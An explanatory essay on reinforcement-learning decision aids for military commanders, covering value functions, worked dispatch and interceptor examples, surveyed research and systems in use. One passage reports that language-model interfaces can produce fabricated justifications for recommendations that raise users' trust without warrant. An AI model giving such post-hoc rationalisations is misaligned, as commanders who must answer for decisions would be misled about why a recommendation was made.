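# Explaining reinforcement-learning decision aids to military commanders

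## Decision aids, reinforcement learning and what an explanation is

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to choose actions. The software tries an action, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many trials shifts its choices toward the actions that score well in the long run. Operations researchers have used it to build decision aids for military commanders. A decision aid is software that recommends or compares actions while a human decides. For example, an aid might advise the officer who dispatches medical evacuation helicopters. A call comes in for a wounded soldier, two helicopters are free, and the aid recommends the farther one, so the officer asks why.

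The recommendation to send the farther helicopter may be sound. *Approximate dynamic programming for the aeromedical evacuation dispatching problem* treats dispatching as a chain of decisions made without knowing how many casualties will come next, where they will be, how badly hurt they will be, or how long each mission will tie up an aircraft. Perhaps only the nearer helicopter can reach the sector where the next calls are likely, and sending it now would leave that sector uncovered. But the recommendation may instead rest on a casualty forecast that last week's fighting made obsolete, or on a scoring rule that gives this patient's injuries too little weight. Whether or not the recommendation is sound, the officer sees only the name of a helicopter on the screen.

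### Advice, and who decides

Military staffs sort decisions by level. At the tactical level, units fight particular engagements and choose, for example, which helicopter or interceptor to use. At the operational level, a commander organizes many such actions into a campaign across a theatre, over days or weeks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) finds that commanders are especially interested in AI at the operational level, where they must combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result.

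Both levels involve force employment, which means commanding, controlling and sustaining the forces a commander already has, as opposed to buying or training them. Before a large decision, the staff usually drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compares them so that the commander can choose. A decision aid can propose courses of action, rank the ones the staff wrote, or recommend a single next step, as with the helicopters.

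A decision aid differs from an autonomous system in that a human decides whether to use force. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes officers using an AI platform to speed up a strike decision at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026. A human approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire. Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero said the decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. He also said that systems that can fire without a human in the loop already exist. Another soldier at the exercise objected to that prospect: "I would never be comfortable delegating the decision that I hold as an officer."

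The line between recommending and deciding is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on whether the person who approves has any grounds for saying no. An officer who has three minutes and no reasons to examine still formally makes the decision, but the software has already done much of the deciding. The case for explanations therefore applies whenever someone has to answer for a machine's recommendation, whatever one's view of autonomous weapons.

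### Learning by trial

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the few standard terms. A *state* is the situation as the system represents it, for example where each helicopter is, which are busy and which calls are waiting. An *action* is one of the choices open in that state. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A *reward* is a number that scores the step, for instance a high number for collecting an urgent casualty quickly. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

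The aim is a policy that earns the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on then add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

Training starts with a poor policy. The program sends simulated helicopters to simulated casualties, receives rewards, adjusts its estimates of which actions lead to higher rewards, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. It trains in a simulator because nobody would let it learn through mistakes that kill real patients, and because, as CSET points out, data about combat are limited. However, some of a simulator's assumptions are much more reliable than others. Flight times follow from physics, but the location of the next casualty depends on what an enemy chooses to do, and CSET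 warns that accurate models do not exist for predictions about human interactions.

Much of the military work on reinforcement learning uses the name "approximate dynamic programming". Dynamic programming is the classic way to compute the best policy for a sequence of decisions, and it works through every state. *A review of approximate dynamic programming applications within military operations research* (Rempel and Cai, 2021) gives two reasons why that often fails. The first is the "curse of dimensionality", which means that there are too many states to work through. If each helicopter can be in any of ten conditions, four helicopters give 10,000 combinations and twelve give a trillion, even without counting waiting casualties. The second is the "curse of modelling", the difficulty of writing down how the world responds to each action. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the exact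 computation with estimates, and Rempel and Cai note that many disciplines call it reinforcement learning.

The two traditions do not overlap perfectly. Milani and colleagues define reinforcement learning as a setting in which the learner does not know the reward and transition rules, whereas the analysts in the evacuation study wrote those rules themselves and approximated only the solution. For the officer with two helicopters, the difference matters less than one might expect, because either way the recommendation comes from an estimate of the future that no person worked out by hand.

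Explaining such a recommendation differs from explaining the output of an image classifier. When software labels a vehicle in a drone picture as a tank, an analyst can check the label by looking at the picture. An officer advised to send the farther helicopter has nothing comparable to look at, because the reason for the advice depends on calls that have not come in yet.

### What counts as an explanation

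People use "explainable" for several different things, and a buyer who asks for one can easily get another.

An *interpretable model* is readable as it stands. The usual example is a small decision tree, such as "if the casualty is urgent and a helicopter is within fifteen minutes, send it; otherwise keep the northern helicopter back." The officer can follow the branches and read the rule that produced the recommendation. Milani and colleagues call this intrinsic interpretability. But an ordinary tree splits on one variable at a time and handles approximate reasoning badly. Researchers have devised richer formats that avoid these limits, though some take effort to learn to read.

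A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate model or procedure after the fact, while the policy itself stays opaque. For example, an analyst might train a decision tree to imitate a neural network (a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly) and show the officer the tree. The tree is a surrogate policy. It may imitate the network well, but it shows its own logic, so where the two differ, the officer is reading about the wrong policy. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what actually determined the choice, is therefore important.

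Sentences in plain English are the riskiest form of post-hoc explanation. Some researchers have trained systems on actions that people had explained, so that the systems produce similar explanations for new actions. These explanations sound reasonable because people wrote the examples, but they may have no connection to how the policy chose its action. Milani and colleagues caution against such rationalisations, which can raise a user's trust without justifying it.

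*Transparency* here means disclosing what data went into the system, how its makers tested it and where it is known to fail. It concerns the system or the organisation behind it, not any particular recommendation. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts had called on the Pentagon in November 2026 to tell the public more about its central AI office. They were asking for transparency, but even full disclosure would not answer the dispatching officer's question about the farther helicopter. A perfectly faithful account of one recommendation, in turn, can leave out that the designers simulated only clear weather.

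Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers one recommendation, such as why the aid chose this helicopter now. A *global* explanation covers the whole policy, such as whether the aid always holds an aircraft back in the north, or gives up on distant casualties when calls pile up. The duty officer mostly needs local explanations, but whoever decides to put the aid into service needs global ones, because sensible explanations of many single cases do not show what the policy will do in the next case. Milani and colleagues call explanations of long-term behaviour critical for judging an agent's overall competency, and say they are less studied than other kinds.

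Even a local question has more than one proper answer. The explanation might cite features of the situation ("two urgent calls are waiting near the first helicopter's base") or the aims behind the reward ("keeping the sector covered outweighed nine minutes of delay"). An officer who disagrees can check the facts in the first case and argue about priorities in the second.

The *explainability gap* is the difference between what a user must know to judge a recommendation and what the system provides. The system gives the dispatching officer only the name of a helicopter. The officer also needs to know whether the aid predicts more calls and from where, how heavily it weighted the delay to this patient, and whether its inputs include something the officer happens to know, such as that the farther crew is near the end of its duty day.

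Defined this way, the gap depends on the user and the task as much as on the software, so a programmer and a brigade commander looking at the same screen face different gaps. More output does not necessarily narrow the gap. A complete printout of a neural network's weights would be useless to the commander. Milani and colleagues list two measures that apply here. Relevancy is whether an explanation gives insight to a particular audience, and cognitive load is the mental effort it demands. They concede that both are hard to measure.

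### What is in use in 2026

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, which grew out of a 2017 project to apply machine learning to drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives the fullest technical description. Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, radar and signals intelligence. Computer vision software trained on millions of labelled images detects objects in this data. It draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Military and industry sources told CBS News in May 2026 that operators query the system through Claude, a large language model (software that generates text) made by Anthropic.

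Maven has spread quickly. By March 2026 it had more than 20,000 active users and was running in every US combatant command. An agreement of 1 October opened it to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven is now also used for logistics, force readiness, and modelling and simulation.

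The published descriptions don't establish whether any of this is reinforcement learning. They mention data fusion, computer vision and language models. The component closest to the helicopter problem is an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes the weapons platform and munition for each target. Tom's Hardware describes its output, but developers could build such a tool with reinforcement learning, ordinary optimisation or hand-written rules.

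Labels are even less helpful than they were a year ago. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in November the Pentagon office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the existing programmes continue as before, and the new name doesn't describe how any of them works.

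Other aids are closer to experiments. COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, uses generative AI to draft and compare courses of action, and the Army tried it at Fort Irwin in July 2026. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release from the military's news service, DVIDS, calls it an experimental platform. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. The article also describes persisting concerns about how to govern these agents. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reported that two vendors' systems in the Air Force's 2025 DASH wargames produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems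 in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so the ranking largely determines which ones a commander considers, and the ranking needs explaining. Targeting raises the same problem. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. The two figures come from different settings, but if 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which is too little to read a five-minute explanation.

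An operator can ask a language-model interface for the reasons behind a recommendation, but CSET lists fabricated justifications among the known failings of language models, along with a tendency to make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Unless something ties the model's answer to the computation behind the recommendation, it is a post-hoc rationalisation of the sort Milani and colleagues warn about.

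Published research on reinforcement learning for force employment mostly uses simulators. For example, in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to manage the sensor of a platform watching patrolling targets in StarCraft II, a commercial video game. They compared training with ideal sensors against training with noisy ones. For another test problem, planning air attacks, they used no learning and instead compared a mixed integer program, which searches for the best plan under explicit constraints, with a simple heuristic.

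Walsh and colleagues also rate command problems by how quickly circumstances change enough to make past learning outdated. In their example, knowledge should hold for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. An officer using a policy trained for such a problem would first want to know when the training took place.

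## How a value-function policy chooses an action

For each available action, a value-function policy adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the reward still to come from the resulting situation. It recommends the action with the highest total. When it recommends the farther of two helicopters, the reason is usually the estimate of later reward, because the nearer helicopter reaches the patient sooner and earns more immediately.

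### Bellman's equation

A Markov decision process has states s, actions a, an immediate reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ and a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) describe the two quantities that a learner tries to estimate. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

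In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how the values of successive states fit together. For the best possible policy, his equation is:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The sum Σ adds up the values of all possible next states, each weighted by its probability. The bracket therefore contains the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, which together make up the action value Q(s,a). The value of the current state is the largest Q(s,a) among the available actions. Once a program has the state values, it only needs to compute Q(s,a) for each action and choose the action with the largest.

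The equation looks circular because V appears on both sides. If the operation has a fixed end, the program avoids this problem by working backwards (Powell, 2019, *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*). It sets all values after the last period to zero, computes the value of every state in the last period, and then repeats the calculation for each earlier period until it reaches the start. If there is no fixed end, the program starts from guesses and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

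Many operations researchers attach the value to a slightly different moment, just after the decision and before anything else has happened. Powell calls this the post-decision state. The helicopter has left, but the next call has not come in. The rule then becomes:

choose the action that maximises r(s,a) + γ × V(situation just after a)

The estimated value is already an average over the possible next calls, so the program no longer has to compute one each time it makes a recommendation.

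### Two helicopters

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A routine casualty call comes in and two helicopters are free. H1 is near, at a base by a busy sector. H2 is far, at a base by a quiet sector. Sending H1 earns an immediate reward of 8 and sending H2 earns 6. The discount factor is 0.9, and the policy estimates future value as:

18 + 7 × (helicopters left by the busy sector) + 2 × (helicopters left by the quiet sector)

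| | Send H1 | Send H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 8 | 6 |
| Left by the busy sector | 0 | 1 |
| Left by the quiet sector | 1 | 0 |
| Future value | 18 + 2 = 20 | 18 + 7 = 25 |
| Future value × 0.9 | 18 | 22.5 |
| Total | 26 | 28.5 |

The policy sends H2, whereas the usual practice would send H1. Jenkins's 2019 dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Strategic Location and Dispatch Management of Assets in a Military Medical Evacuation*, describes the military's current rule as sending the closest available helicopter, regardless of how urgent the call is or where the next calls are likely to come from.

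The discount factor determines how much future rewards count in the policy's choice. At zero, the policy would compare only the immediate rewards, 8 and 6, and send H1, as the closest-available rule does. At 0.4, both totals are 16, and above that the policy sends H2.

A real dispatcher has more than two options. In Jenkins's model, the dispatcher may queue a call even though a helicopter is free, to keep that helicopter for a more urgent call that may come soon. The dispatcher may also turn down a call and leave it to other transport. Each of these options would be another column in the table above, with its own total.

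The rewards also come from somebody's judgement. Jenkins multiplies the number of casualties by a quantity that shrinks as the response time grows, and by an urgency weight of 1 for urgent calls, 0.1 for priority calls and 0.01 for routine ones. At equal response times, one urgent casualty therefore counts as much as a hundred routine ones. A commander might well choose another ratio, which would lead training to produce a different policy.

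### Why nobody can compute the exact values

The 18, 7 and 2 in the example are estimates. An analyst can calculate exact values only if the problem's states and actions are few enough to list in a table, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field. The transition rule alone requires a probability for each pair of states under each action. The 10,000 combinations of four helicopters, with four actions, would require 400 million probabilities.

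Powell estimates that solving a problem takes roughly less than a minute with one state variable, minutes or perhaps an hour with two, easily a week or a month with three, and possibly a year or more with four. Faster computers shorten these times, but each added variable still multiplies the work.

Powell counts three curses of dimensionality rather than the usual one, because possible actions and outcomes can multiply as well as states. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten helicopters with ten waiting calls. Outcomes are also numerous in Jenkins's test scenario, which is set in southern Azerbaijan and has 55 centres around which casualties occur, three levels of urgency and one to four casualties per call. Even if calls came only from the centres themselves, the next call could be any of 660 kinds and could arrive at any moment.

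Jenkins's states also include the current time and when each helicopter should finish its mission. These times are continuous, so no table could list all the states.

The Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current one, tends to enlarge the state further. If yesterday's fighting helps to predict today's casualties, the analyst has to include it in the state. A Markov decision process also assumes that the system observes the state in full, which it rarely does when there is an enemy. A more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns a probability to each situation that might be the true one. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact solution of such models "wildly intractable". Jenkins avoids the problem by not modelling the enemy's choices. In his model, calls arrive at random at a constant average rate.

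### Three ways to estimate a value

The simplest estimate of the value function is a lookup table that groups similar situations. For two sectors, the table might record only whether zero, one or several helicopters remain near each, which gives nine cells. A program can fill these quickly, and a person can read them. But every situation in a cell gets the same value, whether the queue is empty or full. Powell describes a refinement that combines several tables, some coarse and some fine.

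A weighted sum is more flexible. The analyst picks features of the situation, called basis functions and written φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and training finds a weight θ for each:

V(s) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

The invented example has this form, with two basis functions that count the helicopters remaining near each sector and weights of 18, 7 and 2. Jenkins uses eight kinds of basis function. For each helicopter, they give whether it is free, how long until it hands over its patients, how long until it can take another mission, and the urgency and number of the casualties it is serving. For each queued call, they give its urgency, its number of casualties and how long each helicopter would need to deal with it. With four helicopters and five queued calls, that makes 50 numbers.

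Each weight in a plain sum has a fixed meaning. In the example, one more helicopter by the busy sector is always worth 7, so a fifth would add as much as the first. This is implausible because four may already cover the sector. Jenkins uses a third-order polynomial of his basis functions, which allows such effects to level off but adds more weights.

A neural network can represent more complicated patterns. Jenkins also trained a small one on the same features, trying three, five and seven units in its middle layer. Each unit adds up the features using its own weights and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, and the network combines the units' results into one value. With 50 features and three units, the network has 153 weights. No single weight gives the worth of a helicopter by the busy sector, because that worth now varies with the queue, the other helicopters and everything else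 in the input, so nobody can read it off as they could the 7.

The extra flexibility also requires much more data. In Powell's example, an analyst who knows the general shape of a smooth curve could fit it with ten data points, while a neural network might need hundreds or thousands. He says a deep network can take tens of millions of training iterations and still give poor solutions. In his experience, value estimates work best when the analyst can exploit some known structure in the problem. Rempel and Cai nevertheless mention successful deployments of this approach for scheduling truck drivers and managing locomotives and expensive spare parts.

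### One learning step

Q-learning, the method that Powell places at the core of reinforcement learning, shows how experience changes an estimate. The program takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and computes a sample:

sample = reward + γ × (highest action value in the next state)

It then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the sample. The learning rate α sets how far:

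new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × sample

Suppose that in the invented example the current estimate for sending H2 is 28.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The simulator sends H2 and returns a reward of 6. An urgent call then comes in from the busy sector, where H1 is waiting, and the best action in this new situation has an estimated value of 30. The sample is 6 + 0.9 × 30 = 33. The new estimate is 0.9 × 28.5 + 0.1 × 33 = 28.95.

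One good outcome therefore raises the estimate only slightly, and a run with no call from the busy sector might lower it again. Over many runs the estimate approaches an average. But the 30 in the calculation was also an estimate, so an error in the value of one situation can spread to the situations that lead to it.

In a lookup table, this step changes one entry. In a weighted sum or a network, it changes weights, each of which affects the values of many situations, so the policy can put a value on a situation that never came up in training. In each of five to fifteen rounds, Jenkins's program simulates between 1,000 and 10,000 transitions under the current policy, fits new weights to the results, and uses those weights to make decisions in the next round.

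If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the fitting program may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight that cancels it. Jenkins adds a penalty on large weights to limit this. Without the penalty, someone who read only the positive weight could badly overrate that feature's importance.

### Policies that choose in other ways

Not every policy uses a value function. Powell sorts all policies for sequential decisions into four classes, and the helicopter problem has a version of each:

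- A direct rule goes straight from the situation to an action. For example: send the nearest helicopter, unless the call is routine and that helicopter is the last one by the busy sector. A neural network that outputs an action is also a direct rule in this sense. Powell's term is "policy function approximation".
- A short-sighted optimisation finds the best action for the present, with some adjustment that makes it behave well over time. The aid might minimise flight time but add ten minutes for taking the last helicopter from the busy sector. Analysts try different penalties in a simulator and keep the best one. Powell calls this "cost function approximation".
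- A value-function policy adds an estimate of future value to the immediate reward, as in the example with H1 and H2.
- A lookahead policy plans ahead at the moment of decision. It might simulate the next six hours of calls many times for each helicopter and compare the results.

Powell claims that every policy belongs to one of these classes or combines several. He also believes, without giving a count, that direct rules and adjusted short-sighted optimisations solve the great majority of real problems, although academic research favours value functions and lookahead. His firmer evidence is an energy storage study he wrote with Stephan Meisel, in which any of the four classes could perform best, depending on the data. Developers therefore need to justify choosing a value function over simpler rules, and a buyer can reasonably ask whether they compared them.

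Combinations can change what the numbers mean. An analyst may first fit the weights to estimate future value and then adjust them, keeping changes that increase the policy's reward in simulation. Powell cites work on ambulance redeployment that does this. The adjusted policy may well perform better, but he points out that the weighted sum no longer estimates the value of a state. If the designers of H1 and H2's policy had tuned it this way, a screen that labelled the 25 "expected future reward" would be wrong, even though the 25 helped determine the choice.

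Actor-critic methods are easy to confuse with value-function policies because they also learn values. They train two models, usually neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in the situation and outputs an action or a probability for each action. The critic estimates value. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) explains that the program uses the critic's estimates during training to adjust the actor's weights. Actions that turn out better than the critic estimated become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely.

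One reason to use an actor is that finding the action with the highest total can take a lot of computation. A program can easily compare two helicopters, but it cannot list and score every action for a formation that can take any heading and any speed. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) notes that, for this kind of reason, running a policy built from values alone can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

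After training, the actor chooses without the critic. It might give H2 a probability of 0.8 and H1 a probability of 0.2 without computing 28.5 or 26. The developers could still show the officer the critic's estimates, which might help explain how training shaped the actor. But those estimates did not determine the recommendation, and the actor may recommend H2 even where they favour H1.

### What 28.5 leaves out

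Suppose the officer's screen shows "H2: 28.5". The figure is in reward points, not minutes or lives, so it means little without the 26 for H1. Even with both figures, the officer cannot tell whether a difference of 2.5 is large, or whether it is smaller than the likely error in the estimates. The total also does not show how much comes from this patient and how much from later ones, although the program computed the two parts separately and could display them.

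The developers could not add a list of expected calls to the screen, because this policy does not predict individual calls when it makes a recommendation. The simulator generated calls during training, but only their effect on the 18, the 7 and the 2 remains. The weights stay the same until somebody retrains the policy, even if the fighting has moved since training. The future value is also an average, so it does not show the spread of outcomes. A future value of 25 could mean about 25 every time, or 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, and a commander might feel very differently about the two.

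The formula may leave out relevant facts. Suppose H1 is due for maintenance in two hours, which leaves enough time to fly this mission but little time to cover the busy sector afterwards. The formula includes the number of helicopters but not their maintenance schedules, so it still adds the full 7 for keeping H1 behind. If H1's cover is worth nothing, the total for sending H2 is 6 + 0.9 × 18 = 22.2, and the officer should send H1.

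## What has been built for force employment, and how seldom it explains itself

Researchers have built policies like the one for H1 and H2 for many military problems, but they have mostly tested whether the policies earn more reward than current practice, not whether an officer can understand them. Rempel and Cai's 2021 review, the first of approximate dynamic programming in defence, describes 18 applications that support decisions by military or civilian leaders, from developing and preparing forces to employing them. *Aggregating Actor-Critic Value Functions to Support Military Decision-Making* (Vasankari and Virtanen, 2025) lists the review's subjects, which include missile defence, air combat, airlift, medical evacuation, resupply and patrols against illegal fishing.

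The application that Vasankari and Virtanen consider closest to advising a commander treats a battlefield as a network of 16 points. Armies can move or fire, and the friendly side must reach a certain point by a deadline without letting its strength fall too low relative to the enemy's. When the friendly side was twice as strong as the enemy, the program found the best solution in more than 84% of trials. That is a good result for a simple scenario, but a commander who received one of its recommendations could not tell whether it was the best solution.

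### Medical evacuation

Researchers have studied evacuation dispatch with several kinds of value function, so it is a good problem for comparing readable policies with less readable ones.

*Approximate dynamic programming for the aeromedical evacuation dispatching problem* uses the coarse-and-fine grouping of situations that Powell describes and divides the area of operations into zones. With 6 or 12 zones, the problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the estimated policies reached 99.8% and 99.5% of the best possible result. This is a stronger check than most policies get, because it shows how far the approximation falls short of the optimum. With 34 zones, the policy is compared only with sending the closest helicopter, which it beat by 12.4%. The paper also describes its policies as easier for medical planners to use in the field. That may well be right, since grouped situations are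 easier to read than a network's weights, but none of these percentages measure ease of use.

Jenkins compared his weighted sum and his neural network on 30 versions of the Azerbaijan scenario, which differed in features of the problem and in settings of the learning program. The weighted sum did significantly better than closest-available dispatch in 24 versions, and the neural network did so in 27. The network beat the weighted sum in all 30. In the baseline version, the network cut the average response time for urgent casualties by 39 minutes compared with closest-available dispatch.

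The network saved 39 minutes compared with current practice, not with the weighted sum, a formula that people can read and that also beat current practice most of the time. A medical planner would find it hard to give up 39 minutes for readability, but should ask before choosing the network how many of those minutes the weighted sum would also save.

In a companion study, Jenkins let the policy divert a helicopter already on its way to another call and send helicopters to new positions after a mission. The policy's advantage over closest-available dispatch grew as calls came in faster. When calls were rare, it offered little or no benefit over rules that ignore the future. This makes sense because keeping a helicopter in reserve helps only if somebody soon needs it. An odd recommendation therefore deserves more patience from the dispatching officer during heavy fighting than in a quiet week,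 but a screen that shows only the name of a helicopter doesn't convey that difference.

Jenkins does describe how his policies behave overall. His tables give response times and the share of rejected calls for each level of urgency. A planner could use them to check, for example, whether faster responses to urgent casualties mean worse service for routine ones, which somebody should settle before adopting the policy. However, these figures are averages over many simulated calls, so the officer could not use them to find out why the aid recommends H2 for this call.

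### Interceptors and cargo drones

Missile defence has the same structure as evacuation, with interceptors in place of helicopters. An interceptor fired now is not available for the next attack, so the value function has to estimate the value of keeping one.

An invented example shows how much can depend on that estimate. Two missiles are coming in, and the officer has four interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting. If the officer fires two at each missile, the second interceptor matters only when the first one misses, which happens 30% of the time, so on average it stops 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of a missile. If the officer keeps it and two more missiles arrive later, it stops an average of 0.7 of a missile. Keeping it is therefore better whenever the chance of a second attack is above 30%.

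Suppose the simulator used in training produced a second attack 40% of the time. Each interceptor kept back is then worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, more than the 0.21 it would add if fired now, so the aid recommends firing one at each missile. On average this lets 0.6 of a missile through now. An officer who sees only "fire one at each" may think the recommendation is reckless. The officer should overrule it on learning that the enemy has no launchers left, but the screen doesn't show that it depends on the chance of a second attack. As with the helicopter policy's weights, the trained policy keeps only the value 0.28, not the 40% used to calculate it.

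Another application in the review uses cargo drones to resupply scattered Army units, so that fewer truck drivers and aircrews make dangerous trips. Each drone delivers directly, and the enemy or an accident may destroy it on the way. The designers fitted the value function with the same least-squares method that Jenkins used for his weighted sum. Their test case drew on Army experience in Afghanistan and had four crews and eight drones supplying an organisation of 800 people for three months. The learned policy met 57% of the demand, compared with 18% for the benchmark policy.

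Tripling the deliveries is impressive, but the benchmark meets only 18% of demand, and a better simple rule might have closed some of the gap. The learned policy still leaves 43% of demand unmet, so some units will wait while others receive supplies, and their commanders will want to know why. Meeting 57% of demand justifies using the policy in general, but not leaving a particular unit without supplies today.

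### What counts as a good result

These studies judge a policy by its objective value, which is the total reward it earned, as the designers defined it. They compare that value with the result of a benchmark, such as closest-available dispatch, and test whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would be likely to produce in the simulated runs.

Each of the three can mislead on its own. Without a benchmark, an objective value of 5,000 points means nothing to a commander. Without a significance test, a 3% improvement might come from a lucky set of simulated casualties. A statistically significant improvement can still be too small to matter, because running the simulator long enough can make almost any real difference significant.

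Even a study with all three shows only that a policy earns more reward, as its designers defined it, in their own simulator. Establishing this first is reasonable, since nobody needs an explanation of a policy that performs badly. But a policy can pass all of these tests without providing any reason for its recommendations.

Rempel and Cai draw five topics from the trends and gaps they found: the classes of problems that researchers have studied, how to evaluate policies, the advantages of adjusting current practice over replacing it, whether policies still perform well when the scenario changes, and problems that nobody in defence has yet tried. Explanation is not one of the five, but some of them are related to it. Rempel and Cai's example of a changing scenario is a shift from high to low intensity conflict. Jenkins's results show that this shift can remove most of a policy's advantage,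 so an officer would need to be told that it had happened.

### Work since the review

Interest has continued to grow. In a later talk, *Practical applications of reinforcement learning for decision support in defence and security*, Rempel discusses a mass evacuation in the Arctic and mentions a new NATO research group on decision support based on reinforcement learning.

There appears to be no newer review that counts how many force-employment policies come with explanations, so the claim that few do rests on a small sample of published work and on what people in the field say. *Military Decision Support with Actor and Critic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ma, 2024) lists the black-box character of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network does the estimating, first among the method's limitations for military use. Charles River Analytics, a company developing explainable AI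 for the US Air Force, says that the people who work with such agents have not been able to see how the agents decide. The company has a product to promote, but Ma, who has no such interest, makes much the same complaint.

Ma also made one of the few attempts to address this. In his simulation, a target requires between 10 and 50 points of damage, and the aid chooses among seven weapons, each of which does a varying amount. After each shot, the aid learns how much damage is still required and chooses again until the requirement is met. It loses one point for every shot and one for every point of excess damage. In one run, the target required 32 points. The first two weapons did 3 and 1, and the third did 40, which was 12 too many. The score was −15 because the aid lost three points for the shots and 12 for the excess.

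Choosing weapons at random scored about −15 on average. Ordinary Q-learning, which stores its estimates of action values in a table, reached −13.2 in training after 3,000 simulated targets. A deep Q-network, which estimates those values with a neural network, reached −3.4.

Ma then turned the network's choices back into a table that lists the preferred weapon for every level of required damage. The table shows exactly what the network recommends in every case, so anyone can check whether the network picks a light weapon when the target needs one more point of damage and a heavy one when it needs 50. This works only because a single number from 0 to 50 describes the whole situation. Jenkins's dispatching policy uses 50 numbers, so its table would be impossibly large.

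Ma's table also shows which weapon the network prefers but not why, and he uses it to compare two learning methods, not to advise an officer. An officer might want to know whether a heavy weapon would endanger people near the target. The network's output can't be used to judge this, because neither its input nor its reward accounts for those people.

### Air combat

Air combat has attracted much more of this research. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, searched Google Scholar for titles containing both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning" and found 3 from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. Their survey compares 22 works, six of which have public code. The comparison covers mission type, learning algorithm, flight simulator, use of radar and code availability, among other things, but has no entry for explanations.

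The survey also groups the limitations that researchers report in their own work under four headings: unrealistic sensors, a narrow range of scenarios, overly reliable communications, and the computing time needed for training. Explanation isn't among these either. But the survey covers aircraft that fly and fight on their own, without a commander to advise, so the omission is better evidence of what researchers in this area work on than of the state of decision aids.

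Some of these systems are easier to follow than others. Pierron and Lahire describe one for which a Lockheed Martin team trained three policies to fly a simulated F-16, one aggressive, one conservative and one for holding a favourable position. A fourth policy chose among them at each moment. The system beat a US Air Force weapons instructor 5–0 in simulated close combat. The three flying policies took nearly a month to train, and the fourth took up to a week.

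Pierron and Lahire call the resulting behaviour interpretable, which is true up to a point. An observer could see that the aircraft had switched from aggressive to conservative flying, which is more informative than a stream of rudder and throttle settings. But the policy that made the switch was also a trained neural network, so the observer would not know why it had switched. A later system in the survey uses written rules to propose manoeuvres and a neural network to evaluate them. A person could read the rules that produced the options, but not why the network rated one above the others.

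The division into modes might be useful to a commander even if the system doesn't explain its recommendations. "Defend the northern sector" is easier to question than a list of headings and speeds, because the commander can compare it with the plan and see at once if the two conflict.

### Judging proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality, the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if its likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Maathuis trained software to apply this rule. Anyone who relied on such software would have to justify the decision afterwards, perhaps to a court, so explanations matter more here than in most applications.

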